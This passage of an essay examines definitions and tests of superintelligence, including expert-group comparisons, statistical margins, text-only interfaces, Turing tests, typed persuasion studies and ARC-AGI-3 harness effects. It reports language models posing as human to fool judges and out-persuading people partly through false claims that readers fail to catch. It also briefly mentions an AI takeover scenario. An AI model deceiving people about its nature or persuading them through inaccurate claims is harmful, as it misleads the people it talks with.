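For ASI, Genewein and colleagues compare the system with tens of thousands of experts, about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. If 20,000 people work for ten years, they put in 200,000 person-years, or 5,000 careers of forty years each. If the system also has to be ten times faster, it has one year to outperform them.

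A system could supply that much labour without thinking better than an individual expert. In one year, 20,000 copies working at ten times human speed would do 200,000 person-years of work. Genewein and colleagues allow for this, since their ASI may consist of millions of copies acting in parallel. The copies would have to coordinate as well as the experts and outperform them, not just work as many hours. Genewein and colleagues write that a single system at expert level across a broad range of tasks, but no higher, would "arguably" be a form of superintelligence too, somewhere between AGI and ASI. Keep the Future Human would class it as only expert-competitive.

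Many tasks don't benefit from 200,000 person-years of work. Twenty thousand chess players who vote on each move may well play worse than the best of them alone. Genewein and colleagues therefore count the best result the group could achieve, whether from one person or from a team of the ideal size. The system is compared with the best player at chess and with something like a corporation at building a new operating system. This also answers Bostrom's point that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, because the group can choose one person to speak for it.

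A speed requirement can't apply to every task either. Genewein and colleagues list real time among the limits on any ASI, because physical processes take time. If researchers want to know whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years, a system that can't simulate ageing accurately has to wait ten years, as human researchers would. The qualification "virtually all tasks" may cover such cases if there are few of them.

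The experts have to use the technology of 2010 because people with better tools can do more. Otherwise, humans would become harder to outperform every year, even if the people themselves stayed the same. In the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues consider this contrary to the spirit of the comparison, and they believe ten years from a 2010 start would be too short to build one.

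The fixed date doesn't rule out narrower inventions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, so six years was enough in reality to produce a superhuman Go program, though with the help of computer chips that others developed in the meantime. If the imaginary experts may also write programs, an ASI has to beat their best program at Go, which is much harder than beating their best player.

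One could instead define ASI by human obsolescence, the point at which people can add nothing useful to what the system does alone. That wouldn't require a technology date or an imaginary research field. But whether people are obsolete depends on their tools, including other AI systems, and those tools change over time, a problem the fixed date avoids. Obsolescence also depends on more than ability. Even if the system were far better at the work, a country might keep human judges by law, and a firm might keep human staff because computing time is expensive.

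The drawback of the organisation standard is that nobody can carry out the comparison, which would require 20,000 experts to work on a single problem for a decade without any invention made since 2010. The nearest substitute is the record of what research fields achieved in the 2010s, but those fields were not perfectly coordinated or working on one problem.

### Groups that cannot compete

*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), part of the material accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes "superhuman AI" from ASI. Superhuman AI is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true, though it may be only mildly smarter and may still lose to them at a few tasks. ASI "vastly outstrips human intelligence", so that neither individuals nor real-world groups can compete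 with it in any domain of practical importance.

The book mostly uses "superhuman" and "superintelligent" interchangeably. The difference matters in its scenario of an AI takeover, which begins with systems that are superhuman but not yet superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI could cause human extinction without being superintelligent, so the lower threshold is the important one for their argument.

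Real companies and governments have internal rivalries and poor communication, which makes them weaker opponents than the well-coordinated experts that Genewein and colleagues describe. But they also have current technology. A government that acquired an ASI could presumably compete with another ASI. Read literally, the definition would then disqualify both systems, although neither had become less capable. A definition based on real groups therefore needs to specify which AI those groups may use, just as a definition based on imaginary groups needs to specify a date.

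### Twice the gap between the best and the median

Words such as "vastly" don't specify the size of the lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes superintelligence as systems "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks", without giving a figure or specifying which humans. Suppose that in some field an expert is rated 600 points above the median adult and the best person 1,000 points above. A system rated 900 points above the median adult would be vastly ahead of most people and 300 points ahead of the expert, but it would still lose to the best person more often than not.

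The AI Futures Project does give a figure. At nearly every cognitive task, an ASI must be ahead of the best humans by a gap "2x greater" than their own lead over the median professional. That phrase could mean either two or three times as large. The forecasters give an equation for a similar milestone in AI research, and they refer to it for ASI as well. It shows that they mean twice as large:

s_ASI − s_best = 2 × (s_best − s_median)

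Here s is the number of standard deviations above the median, where a standard deviation measures how widely people's abilities are spread. The median is at zero, so s_ASI is three times s_best. To find s for a given level of ability, the forecasters take the share of people below that level and look up the corresponding point on a normal distribution, the bell curve. No real population contains anyone near the level of an ASI, so they imagine drawing an unlimited number of people, for instance from parallel Earths.

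The requirement depends heavily on how exceptional the best human is.

| Best human is one in | s_best | s_ASI | A human at ASI level would be one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 670 billion |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 10^20 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 14.3 | 5 × 10^45 |

If a profession grows from 1,000 members to a million, its best member is likely to be better, and the standard for ASI rises from about 9 to about 14 standard deviations. Because the size and quality of a profession can affect the result, the forecasters imagine a profession made up of everyone who took the SATs, the American college entrance tests, and suppose that they were all professionally trained in the task. They define the "median professional" as the median of this group, which makes the median comparable across fields.

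The table shows how rare an imaginary person would be, not how good their work would be, so the lead over the best human may be large or small in practice. If ratings rise in proportion to standard deviations, and the best person in a field is 400 points above the median professional, an ASI must be 800 points above the best person and would win 99% of comparisons. If the best person leads the median professional by only 50 points, the ASI must lead the best person by 100 points and would win 64%. The Strong Turing Test requires 95% in both cases.

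The forecasters also describe the milestones in terms of jobs. Their top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If it appeared today, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but must be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's AI-relevant computing power.

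An ASI must automate the same share of jobs while exceeding the best human by the required gap. This requirement is hard to apply to work whose quality has an upper limit. Once a payroll is correct and on time, a system can do it more cheaply but not much better. If more than one remote job in twenty consisted of such work, no system could meet the requirement unless cost and speed also counted as quality.

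### A margin that grows with the number of tasks

Statistics offers another way to set a margin. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, grades systems from level 0, fixed automation, to level 5, superintelligence. The name refers to Kardashev's scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they can use. At level 5, a system must outperform ensembles of human experts, or the best existing automated systems, in every family of tasks and under the same limits on cost and equipment. For a family with n tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, the standardised margin is

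m = (q_A − q_H) / (sd / √n)

where q_A is the system's average score, q_H is the experts' average score, and sd is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores from task to task. Chojecki suggests that m should be at least 2.

Suppose the system averages 0.71, the experts average 0.70, the standard deviation is 0.2, and the family has 1,600 tasks. Then m = 0.01 / (0.2 / √1,600) = 2, so the system passes with a lead of one hundredth of the scale.

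The formula measures how confident a tester can be that a lead exists. Dividing by √n is correct for that purpose, because a larger test can detect a smaller difference, but it also means the lead needed to pass shrinks as the test grows.

| Tasks in the family | Smallest lead that passes, with sd 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.179 |
| 100 | 0.040 |
| 1,600 | 0.010 |
| 160,000 | 0.001 |

A system with a lead of 0.15 would not qualify on a family of five tasks, the smallest the scale permits, but one with a lead of 0.002 would qualify on a family of 160,000. So anyone who wanted a system to qualify could add more tasks of the same kind.

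Requiring a pass in every family reduces the role of luck but doesn't fix this. A system whose true margin is exactly 2 would score below 2 about half the time by chance. To have a 95% chance of passing in all of 20 independent families, it would need a true margin of about 4.8 in each. With 1,600 tasks per family, that margin is still a lead of only 0.024.

Chojecki also sets other requirements for level 5, including high scores for coordination and cost, continuing self-improvement, and a large increase in the system's overall score since level 4, so a trivial lead over the experts wouldn't be enough on its own. But the increase is measured against the system's own earlier score, so it doesn't establish how far the system is ahead of people. Chojecki also proves that a level 3 system will eventually reach level 5 under certain conditions. One condition is that each standardised margin keeps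 growing at some minimum rate until it reaches the threshold, so the proof assumes much of what it would need to show about overtaking the experts.

An effect-size rule would set a minimum for the lead itself. The simplest version leaves out √n and divides the lead by the standard deviation. In the example, this gives 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05, whether the family has 1,600 tasks or a million. Statisticians commonly treat an effect size of 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large.

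If the differences follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.05 means that the system does better on about 52% of tasks, which is equivalent to about 14 rating points. An effect of 1 corresponds to 84% of tasks, and the Strong Turing Test's 95% requires an effect of about 1.64.

The tester must still allow for chance. A sensible rule would require the measured lead, minus two standard errors (each sd / √n), to exceed the chosen minimum. For a minimum lead of 0.2, which is an effect of 1 in the example, the system must lead by more than 0.24 on 100 tasks or 0.21 on 1,600. Adding tasks makes the measurement more precise but never lowers the required lead below 0.2.

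The meaning of such a rule depends on which standard deviation it uses. Chojecki's formula uses the standard deviation of the lead across tasks, so a small but very consistent lead produces a large effect. Dividing by the spread among human experts, as the AI Futures Project does in its own way, would compare the lead with the differences between people. If experts' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, a lead of 0.01 would be a fifth of that, and many individual experts would still outscore the system.

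A minimum lead can also be impossible to reach when the experts already score near the top of the scale. If they average 0.95 out of 1, even a perfect system can lead by only 0.05, so it would fail a rule that required 0.2. The tester would have to find harder tasks or use a measure without a maximum, such as correct results per hour.

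## What a text-only interface allows and what it rules out

A system could far outperform the best specialists in a written exam and still be unable to do a simple physical task, such as boiling an egg. Whether that inability disqualifies it as a superintelligence depends on the interface the definition allows. Plain text is the narrowest interface people commonly propose, and Alan Turing gave the original argument for it.

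In Turing's imitation game of 1950, a human interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing wanted to separate people's intellectual abilities from their physical ones. Typing hides the voice and the body, so the machine isn't penalised for its appearance, just as a man isn't considered stupid for losing a race against an aeroplane. Turing believed that questions and answers could still cover almost any field of human activity.

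The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought typed conversation left out too much. His 1989 "Total Turing Test" also requires a machine to perceive, move and handle objects as a person does, so only a robot could pass. Harnad argued that words get their meaning partly from a speaker's contact with the things they refer to, which a machine that deals only in words lacks. Read strictly, his test would fail a person paralysed from the neck down, so it is a poor minimum for intelligence. It is still a reasonable demand on a system that is supposed to exceed humans at virtually everything.

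### A Turing test in 2025

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Turing's game with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with a person and a program, side by side on a split screen, then picked the one that seemed human.

Interrogators picked the language model GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When it was given no persona but was instructed to convince the interrogator that it was human, they picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so they could usually spot a weak program. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* also mentions a replication with 15-minute conversations.

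A win rate of 73% corresponds to a lead of about 173 rating points, but the contest tested how human a witness seemed. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Ignorance was one of the better clues that a witness was a person, so a system that could prove an open conjecture in seconds would have had to hide that ability in order to win. Jones and Bergen also made the models wait about 0.3 seconds per character of reply and limited every message to 300 characters, so no interrogator could see a model answer quickly or at length.

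The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate but presumably didn't improve its knowledge of law or medicine, which is further evidence that the test doesn't measure general capability. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can't explain the whole result, because a model has to seem more human than an actual human each time it wins. They still conclude that the test measures humanlikeness rather than measuring intelligence directly. In the Strong Turing Test, the judge picks the better reply, so the model doesn't need to pretend to be human.

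### Three meanings of "text-only"

People call a system "text-only" for three reasons, and an argument about one often doesn't apply to the others. The system may have learned only from text. It may exchange only text with its user, whatever it learned from. Or it may produce only text, but that text runs programs or controls machines.

The case of the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby shows that people can communicate in a very different way from how they learned. After a stroke left him almost completely paralysed, he dictated a book by blinking. According to the course notes *R255*, each word took two minutes and he worked four hours a day for ten months, enough time for about 36,000 words. His means of communicating was far more limited than a chatbot's, but he had spent a lifetime seeing, hearing and handling things.

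| Case | Learned from | Exchanges with others | What the text sets in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bauby dictating his book | a life with all the senses | letters | whatever his readers do |
| A chatbot trained on web pages | text | text | whatever its user does |
| A coding assistant trained on text and images | text and images | text | programs on a computer |
| A planner connected to a laboratory robot | text | text | instruments and materials |

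In *Text is Not the Universal Interface*, Recto (2025) makes a related distinction between text as a data format and text as natural language. A computer's list of file names is text in the first sense, and another program can read it exactly. "Make the bridge strong enough" is natural language and leaves the reader to work out most of the details. Recto quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's complaint about interfaces "too fuzzy to be precise in". This is a fair criticism of specifying a bridge in plain English, but a system restricted to text can also send a table of coordinates and loads, which is as precise as any drawing.

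### How much fits through the channel

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a puzzle is a 30 by 30 grid of squares, each in one of ten colours. Each square carries log2(10), or about 3.32, bits, so the grid carries 900 × 3.32, or about 3,000, bits. Written with one digit per square, the grid takes 900 characters, which fit on a single page.

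Video is a different matter. One frame of 1080p video has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, and uncompressed colour usually takes 24 bits for each pixel. At 30 frames a second, this comes to

1,920 × 1,080 × 24 × 30 ≈ 1.5 billion bits a second

or about 500,000 of the grids every second. Compression removes most of this, because neighbouring pixels and successive frames are so alike. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* puts a high-quality YouTube stream at roughly 8 million bits a second. Text could carry that stream in principle. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, each character holds 6 bits, so the text would have to run at about 1.3 million characters a second.

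Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people process about 10 bits a second in tasks as different as typing, playing video games and memorising cards. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfold takes in about 65 bits while inspecting the cube for 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. The individual estimates range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so the figure of 10 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

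The estimate of 10 bits a second counts only what matters to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, while pressing the same key harder does not. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told the New York Times (Zimmer, 2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make it vastly higher. The figure therefore describes deliberate choices and can't show that 10 bits a second would be enough to control a body.

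*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) timed people and language models in the same kind of conversation. Expert debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, including the time to read and think. At one bit per character, that is about 3 bits a second. The models averaged 294 words per reply, after a delay of less than a second. Such a reply carries about 1,500 bits, so even if it took five seconds to appear in full, the rate would be 300 bits a second.

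| Channel | Approximate bits a second |
|---|---|
| Expert debater composing replies | 3 |
| Fast typist | 10 |
| Person reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Language model, if a 294-word reply takes 5 seconds | 300 |
| High-quality YouTube stream | 8 million |
| Optic nerve, at most | 100 million |
| Uncompressed 1080p video | 1.5 billion |

A person can take in text only as fast as they can read it. At 28 to 45 bits a second, reading 1,500 bits takes between half a minute and a minute, however quickly the model writes. A program that receives the same text doesn't have this limit, which is one reason to treat systems that write to people separately from those that write to machines.

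### Lawrence's embodiment factor

A narrow channel matters more to a system that has a lot to communicate. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, expresses this as a ratio:

embodiment factor = compute power / communication bandwidth

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, divides the number of calculations a computer or person makes each second by the number of bits they can communicate each second. For a desktop computer, he uses about 10 billion calculations and 1 billion bits, which gives a ratio of 10. For a human, he uses 10^18 calculations and 100 bits, which gives 10^16. The figure for human computation is a guess, based on how powerful a computer would have to be to simulate a brain. Lawrence concludes that people can share only a tiny fraction of what they think, so each of them has to model what others know and intend.

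Lawrence (2026) also expresses the factor as the time needed to communicate one second's worth of computation, giving 20 minutes for a computer and 5 billion years for a human. These numbers are very rough. At 2,000 bits a minute, the human rate he uses there, and one bit per calculation, communicating 10^18 calculations would take about one billion years.

The same ratio can describe a language model that communicates only by text. Suppose the model performs 200 billion calculations for each token (a word or piece of a word), and a token averages four characters. At one bit per character, the model performs 50 billion calculations for every bit it sends. Restricting the computer to text raises its embodiment factor from about 10 to about 5 × 10^10, which is still far below Lawrence's estimate for a person.

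A high factor doesn't make the output less valuable, because the result of long work is often short. For example, finding the two prime factors of a 600-digit number can require an enormous amount of computing, but either factor fits in a few lines of text, and anyone with a computer can confirm it by division. The channel is a greater obstacle when the recipient needs to see the whole process or when the result is large.

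### Knowledge and skill outside language

The philosopher Jacob Browning and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in a 2022 essay that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence. In their view, people can communicate with so few words because they share a lot of nonverbal knowledge, such as how objects fall and how faces look, and a system trained only on language lacks that knowledge.

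In a paper co-authored with LeCun, Goldfeder and colleagues use the coffee test to argue that language alone is not enough for intelligence. They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking, are hard for computers, while tasks people find hard, such as chess, are much easier for them. They argue that evolution made people very good at what survival required. A list of tasks that people consider intellectually demanding could therefore leave out some of the hardest things people do.

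A good reply to the claim about training is that written material includes instrument logs, databases and experimental results as well as conversation, and the best way to predict such records is to model whatever produced them. A system that predicted them well enough would know a lot about the world. But people know things that nobody has written down. A joiner who can feel when a chisel is about to slip may be unable to explain it, and a system can't learn this from text if it appears nowhere in the text, even indirectly. Nobody knows how much useful knowledge is of this kind. In any case, most leading models now learn from images as well as text, so the claim about training no longer applies to them.

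Real-time control raises a separate problem, which is delay. A stick standing on its end falls slowly at first and then quickly. For a small starting tilt, the tilt after t seconds is approximately

tilt(t) = starting tilt × cosh(t/τ), with τ = √(2L/3g)

where L is the stick's length, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and cosh is a function that soon grows almost exponentially. For a stick one metre long, τ is about 0.26 seconds.

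| Delay before a correction | Tilt, starting from 1 degree |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1.1 degrees |
| 0.5 seconds | 3.5 degrees |
| 1 second | 23 degrees |

A system that tries to balance a stick by sending one message a second will drop it, even though each correction might take only 10 bits. Fitting more bits into each message wouldn't help unless the channel also became faster. The same applies to catching a ball, driving through traffic or stopping a bleed during surgery.

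A text-only system also cannot run physical experiments itself. Reasoning alone may not reveal when a new alloy will crack, and someone or something else has to melt the metal, test it and report the result.

### Programs, encodings and other people's hands

Much of this depends on what receives the text. A text-only system can't balance the stick by sending a message for each movement, but if the robot has its own computer, the system can send it a short program that reads a sensor and moves the base a hundred times a second. The program runs on the robot, so the delay between messages no longer makes the task impossible. The system may still need several attempts to get the program right, with a report after each fall.

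Zheng and Meister make a similar point about paralysed patients. A patient who can speak could direct a robotic exoskeleton with a command as short as "sip beer", if the robot can work out the movements itself. Likewise, a computer can describe a scene aloud to a blind person instead of sending raw images into the eye. A few words are enough in both cases because the machine processes the images or controls the movements.

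Text can also encode things that aren't language, such as music, molecules, circuit diagrams and three-dimensional shapes. Even when something can be encoded as text, the encoding may be hard to use. A person reading 900 digits row by row will struggle to notice that they form a picture of a tree, but would see it at once if the digits were shown as colours. A language model that receives the digits has all the information, so whether it can identify the tree depends on the model.

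People can carry out instructions too, but text doesn't give them skills they lack. No written instructions would enable a beginner to play a violin concerto tonight. The system would have to find a violinist and persuade her to play, and the performance would be no better than a human can give. A text-only system that acts through people can therefore plan an operation better than any surgeon, but the cutting will be only as good as that of the best surgeon willing to help. It can exceed human physical skill only if its text directs a machine or teaches people to build one.

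### What a better interface would change

One can check whether the text channel limits a system by imagining replacing that channel with the best possible interface and asking whether the task would become easier.

| Task | With text only | With an ideal interface | The limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | possible in principle | no easier | the system's own ability |
| Balance a stick by remote commands | fails if replies are slow | possible | delay in the channel |
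| Find an unexpected mark on a scan | depends on how someone describes or encodes it | possible | bandwidth, or the person describing it |
| Learn a drug's effect after ten years without simulating it | takes ten years | takes ten years | physical time |
| Name a card that nobody has looked at | a guess | a guess until someone turns it over | missing information |

Only the second and third tasks are evidence against text in particular. An ideal robot laboratory would still have to wait for cells to grow, though it would save the time a person spends reading instructions and typing results.

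High bandwidth is most useful when nobody knows beforehand which details will matter. A doctor who knows what to ask can learn a lot from a patient by text, just as 20 yes/no answers in Twenty Questions are enough to pick out one item among 2^20, or about a million. But the doctor has to think of the right question, and the patient has to be able to answer it. If the important detail is an unexpected faint shadow on a scan, a hundred-word description of the scan will probably leave it out, while the image would contain it.

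A fair comparison should also limit the humans to text. A human engineer who could communicate only by text couldn't make coffee in a stranger's kitchen either. Restricting both sides this way removes many tasks from the comparison, but it doesn't make the system any less superhuman at the tasks that remain. Anyone who then claims superintelligence across "virtually all tasks" needs to argue that the missing tasks are few or unimportant.

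### Persuasion by text alone

A text-only system can affect the world by persuading people. Hackenburg and colleagues, from the University of Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and other institutions, compared language models with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with a model or a person, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated.

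| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | The models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. Before the coached round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them. (The models' effect differed slightly between rounds, so the two columns don't add up to the same total.)

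The highest estimate for any person was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the models. Whether this 4-point lead is large enough for superintelligence, even in this one skill, depends on which professionals are used for comparison. If the AI Futures Project's rule applied directly to these points, a superhuman persuader would have to lead the best person by twice that person's lead over the median professional. The required lead is 6 points if the canvassers' average of 6.9 is the professional standard, so the models fall short, but it is 3.2 points if the standard is the debaters' original 8.3, so they pass.

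The models' advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much they can write. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to replies of about 55 words, sent after about 92 seconds, they lost their lead over the coached debaters. The number of checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at telling which claims were false.

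The text interface helped the models, since typing slows people down much more than it slows a computer. Debaters averaged 34 words a minute in these chats, while a comfortable speaking rate is about 160. Speaking at that rate, a model would need almost two minutes to deliver the 294 words it sent almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, and they note that people may be more or less persuasive by voice or face to face. A result like this supports a claim of superhuman persuasion only in typed conversation between strangers.

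The conversations also changed what people did. In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a model raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on donations. Effects on opinions also faded. After five to ten months, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Because only £1 was at stake, the donation experiment can't show how well a model would persuade someone to build a factory or run a clinical trial.

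### Work done through a computer

Many proposals let a system use a whole computer instead of only text. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) suggests a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a machine or a skilled professional gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

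Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI educator, proposes testing whether a machine can do useful work instead of whether it can fool people. He notes that in the Loebner Prize, a competition based on Turing's game, imitating human typing errors helped programs deceive the judges. In Ng's test, the judges keep the tasks secret beforehand so that developers can't tune a system to them. He doesn't specify how many kinds of work a machine must do, and one successful week in a call centre would be weak evidence of generality. The test also excludes physical work, because everything happens through the computer.

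The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of jobs in the United States entirely from home, and that these jobs accounted for 46% of wages. The share that a person could do by text alone must be smaller, since many remote jobs involve calls, images or design software. Jobs outside the 37% also include some computer work, such as writing a nurse's reports or ordering a builder's materials.

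These figures affect whether a system without a body could meet some well-known definitions. A system that met the AI Futures Project's standard of automating 95% of remote jobs would automate about 35% of all American jobs. OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". If wages measure economic value, a system that did every remote job better than any human, and nothing else, would cover 46% of that work, just short of most of it. The system would qualify if it could also do the computer work in a modest share of the remaining jobs, or if "work" in the charter means only mental work.

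## How tools, budgets and test rules change the measured capability

Two testers can use the same interface and still get very different scores from the same model. A language model only takes input and produces text, so it needs other software, called the harness, to play a game or repair a program. The harness determines what the model sees at each step, what it keeps from earlier steps, which tools it has and when it has to stop. The testers also set a budget and decide what counts as cheating, so the score depends on the harness, the budget and the rules as well as the model.

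Definitions of AGI and ASI usually refer to "a system" without saying whether that means the model alone, the model with its tools, or many copies working together. Whoever runs the test then has to choose which of these to measure.

### Games without instructions

One model got two very different scores on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the benchmark's 135 short puzzle games. Anyone can play 25 of them. The foundation keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for a competition.

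The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The first level is easy enough that random moves sometimes solve it, and later levels combine the rules the player has worked out so far.

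The score measures how few actions the player needs. For each level,

level score = (h / a)², where h / a counts as 1.15 at most

Here a is the number of actions the player took and h is the human baseline. Thinking doesn't count as an action. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. In a game with five levels, the first four carry 10/15 of the total weight, so a model that finished only those four, each in twice the baseline number of actions, would get 25% of 10/15, or about 17%. The overall score is the average over all games.

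To save money, the foundation stops a model that has used five times the baseline on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished that slowly earns at most 4%. But the levels come in a fixed order, so a stopped model also loses every later level. For example, a model that needs six times the baseline on level 2 would lose levels 3 to 5, which are worth 80% of the game's score, even if it would have played them as well as a person.

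Ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who finished it. People who never finished the level don't affect its baseline, so 100% is not a typical person's score. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

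### One model, two harnesses

When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and OpenAI thought the harness was holding it back. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of past moves with brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. At one character per cell, each picture takes 4,096 characters, so the record could hold at most 42 pictures, while one level of a public game takes a person about 50 actions.

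OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's reasoning from earlier steps, and "compaction" replaces old material with a summary. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model has to write notes on anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the developer designed for its model, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs at each reasoning setting.

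| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

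Astra's best scores, 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort. The harness also matters more than the effort setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness by 34 points. Many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, as it admits, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

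The argument for the 62.7% figure is that every company's model faces the same conditions, and that deciding what to remember is part of the skill. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. A harness can also contain a lot of its designers' intelligence. In the foundation's early tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. On another game it scored 0.0% either way. As an extreme example, the foundation published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports another complaint, that the Provider Adapter is proprietary and rival developers can't use it.

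The argument for 99.9% is that retained reasoning and compaction are general methods, which OpenAI also uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, rather than tricks for these games. Human testers also kept their train of thought between moves, and someone who lost it after every move would presumably play badly even with good notes. The foundation itself predicted that the most general ideas from harness research would end up inside commercial models, as step-by-step reasoning did. OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, but ARC Prize ran the test.

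The 99.9% figure seems better for a definition about what a system can do, because the product people use has these settings switched on. The Standard harness is better for comparing Astra with another company's model or for finding out how much Astra depends on OpenAI's memory features.

Neither score measures how far ahead of people Astra is. On the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. But the formula gives no extra credit for using fewer than about 87% of the baseline's actions, and no game can score above 100%. A model that used a tenth of the median person's actions could get the same 100% as one that only matched that person. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

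### Tools and teams

ARC Prize also let Astra write and run programs while it played, using a harness called PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. That description is fair, but most definitions would still count the model and its tools as one system, just as a person who uses a spreadsheet can still be said to do accounts.

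It is less clear whether a team of copies counts as one system. The company Symbolica built a harness in which a coordinating model never plays the game itself but sends other models to play and return short written summaries. This team solved all three public games released in an early preview. Genewein and colleagues would presumably accept it as one system, since the ASI they describe may consist of millions of copies. Bostrom's 1998 definition is harder to apply, because it allows a network of computers but excludes companies.

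### Task length and reliability

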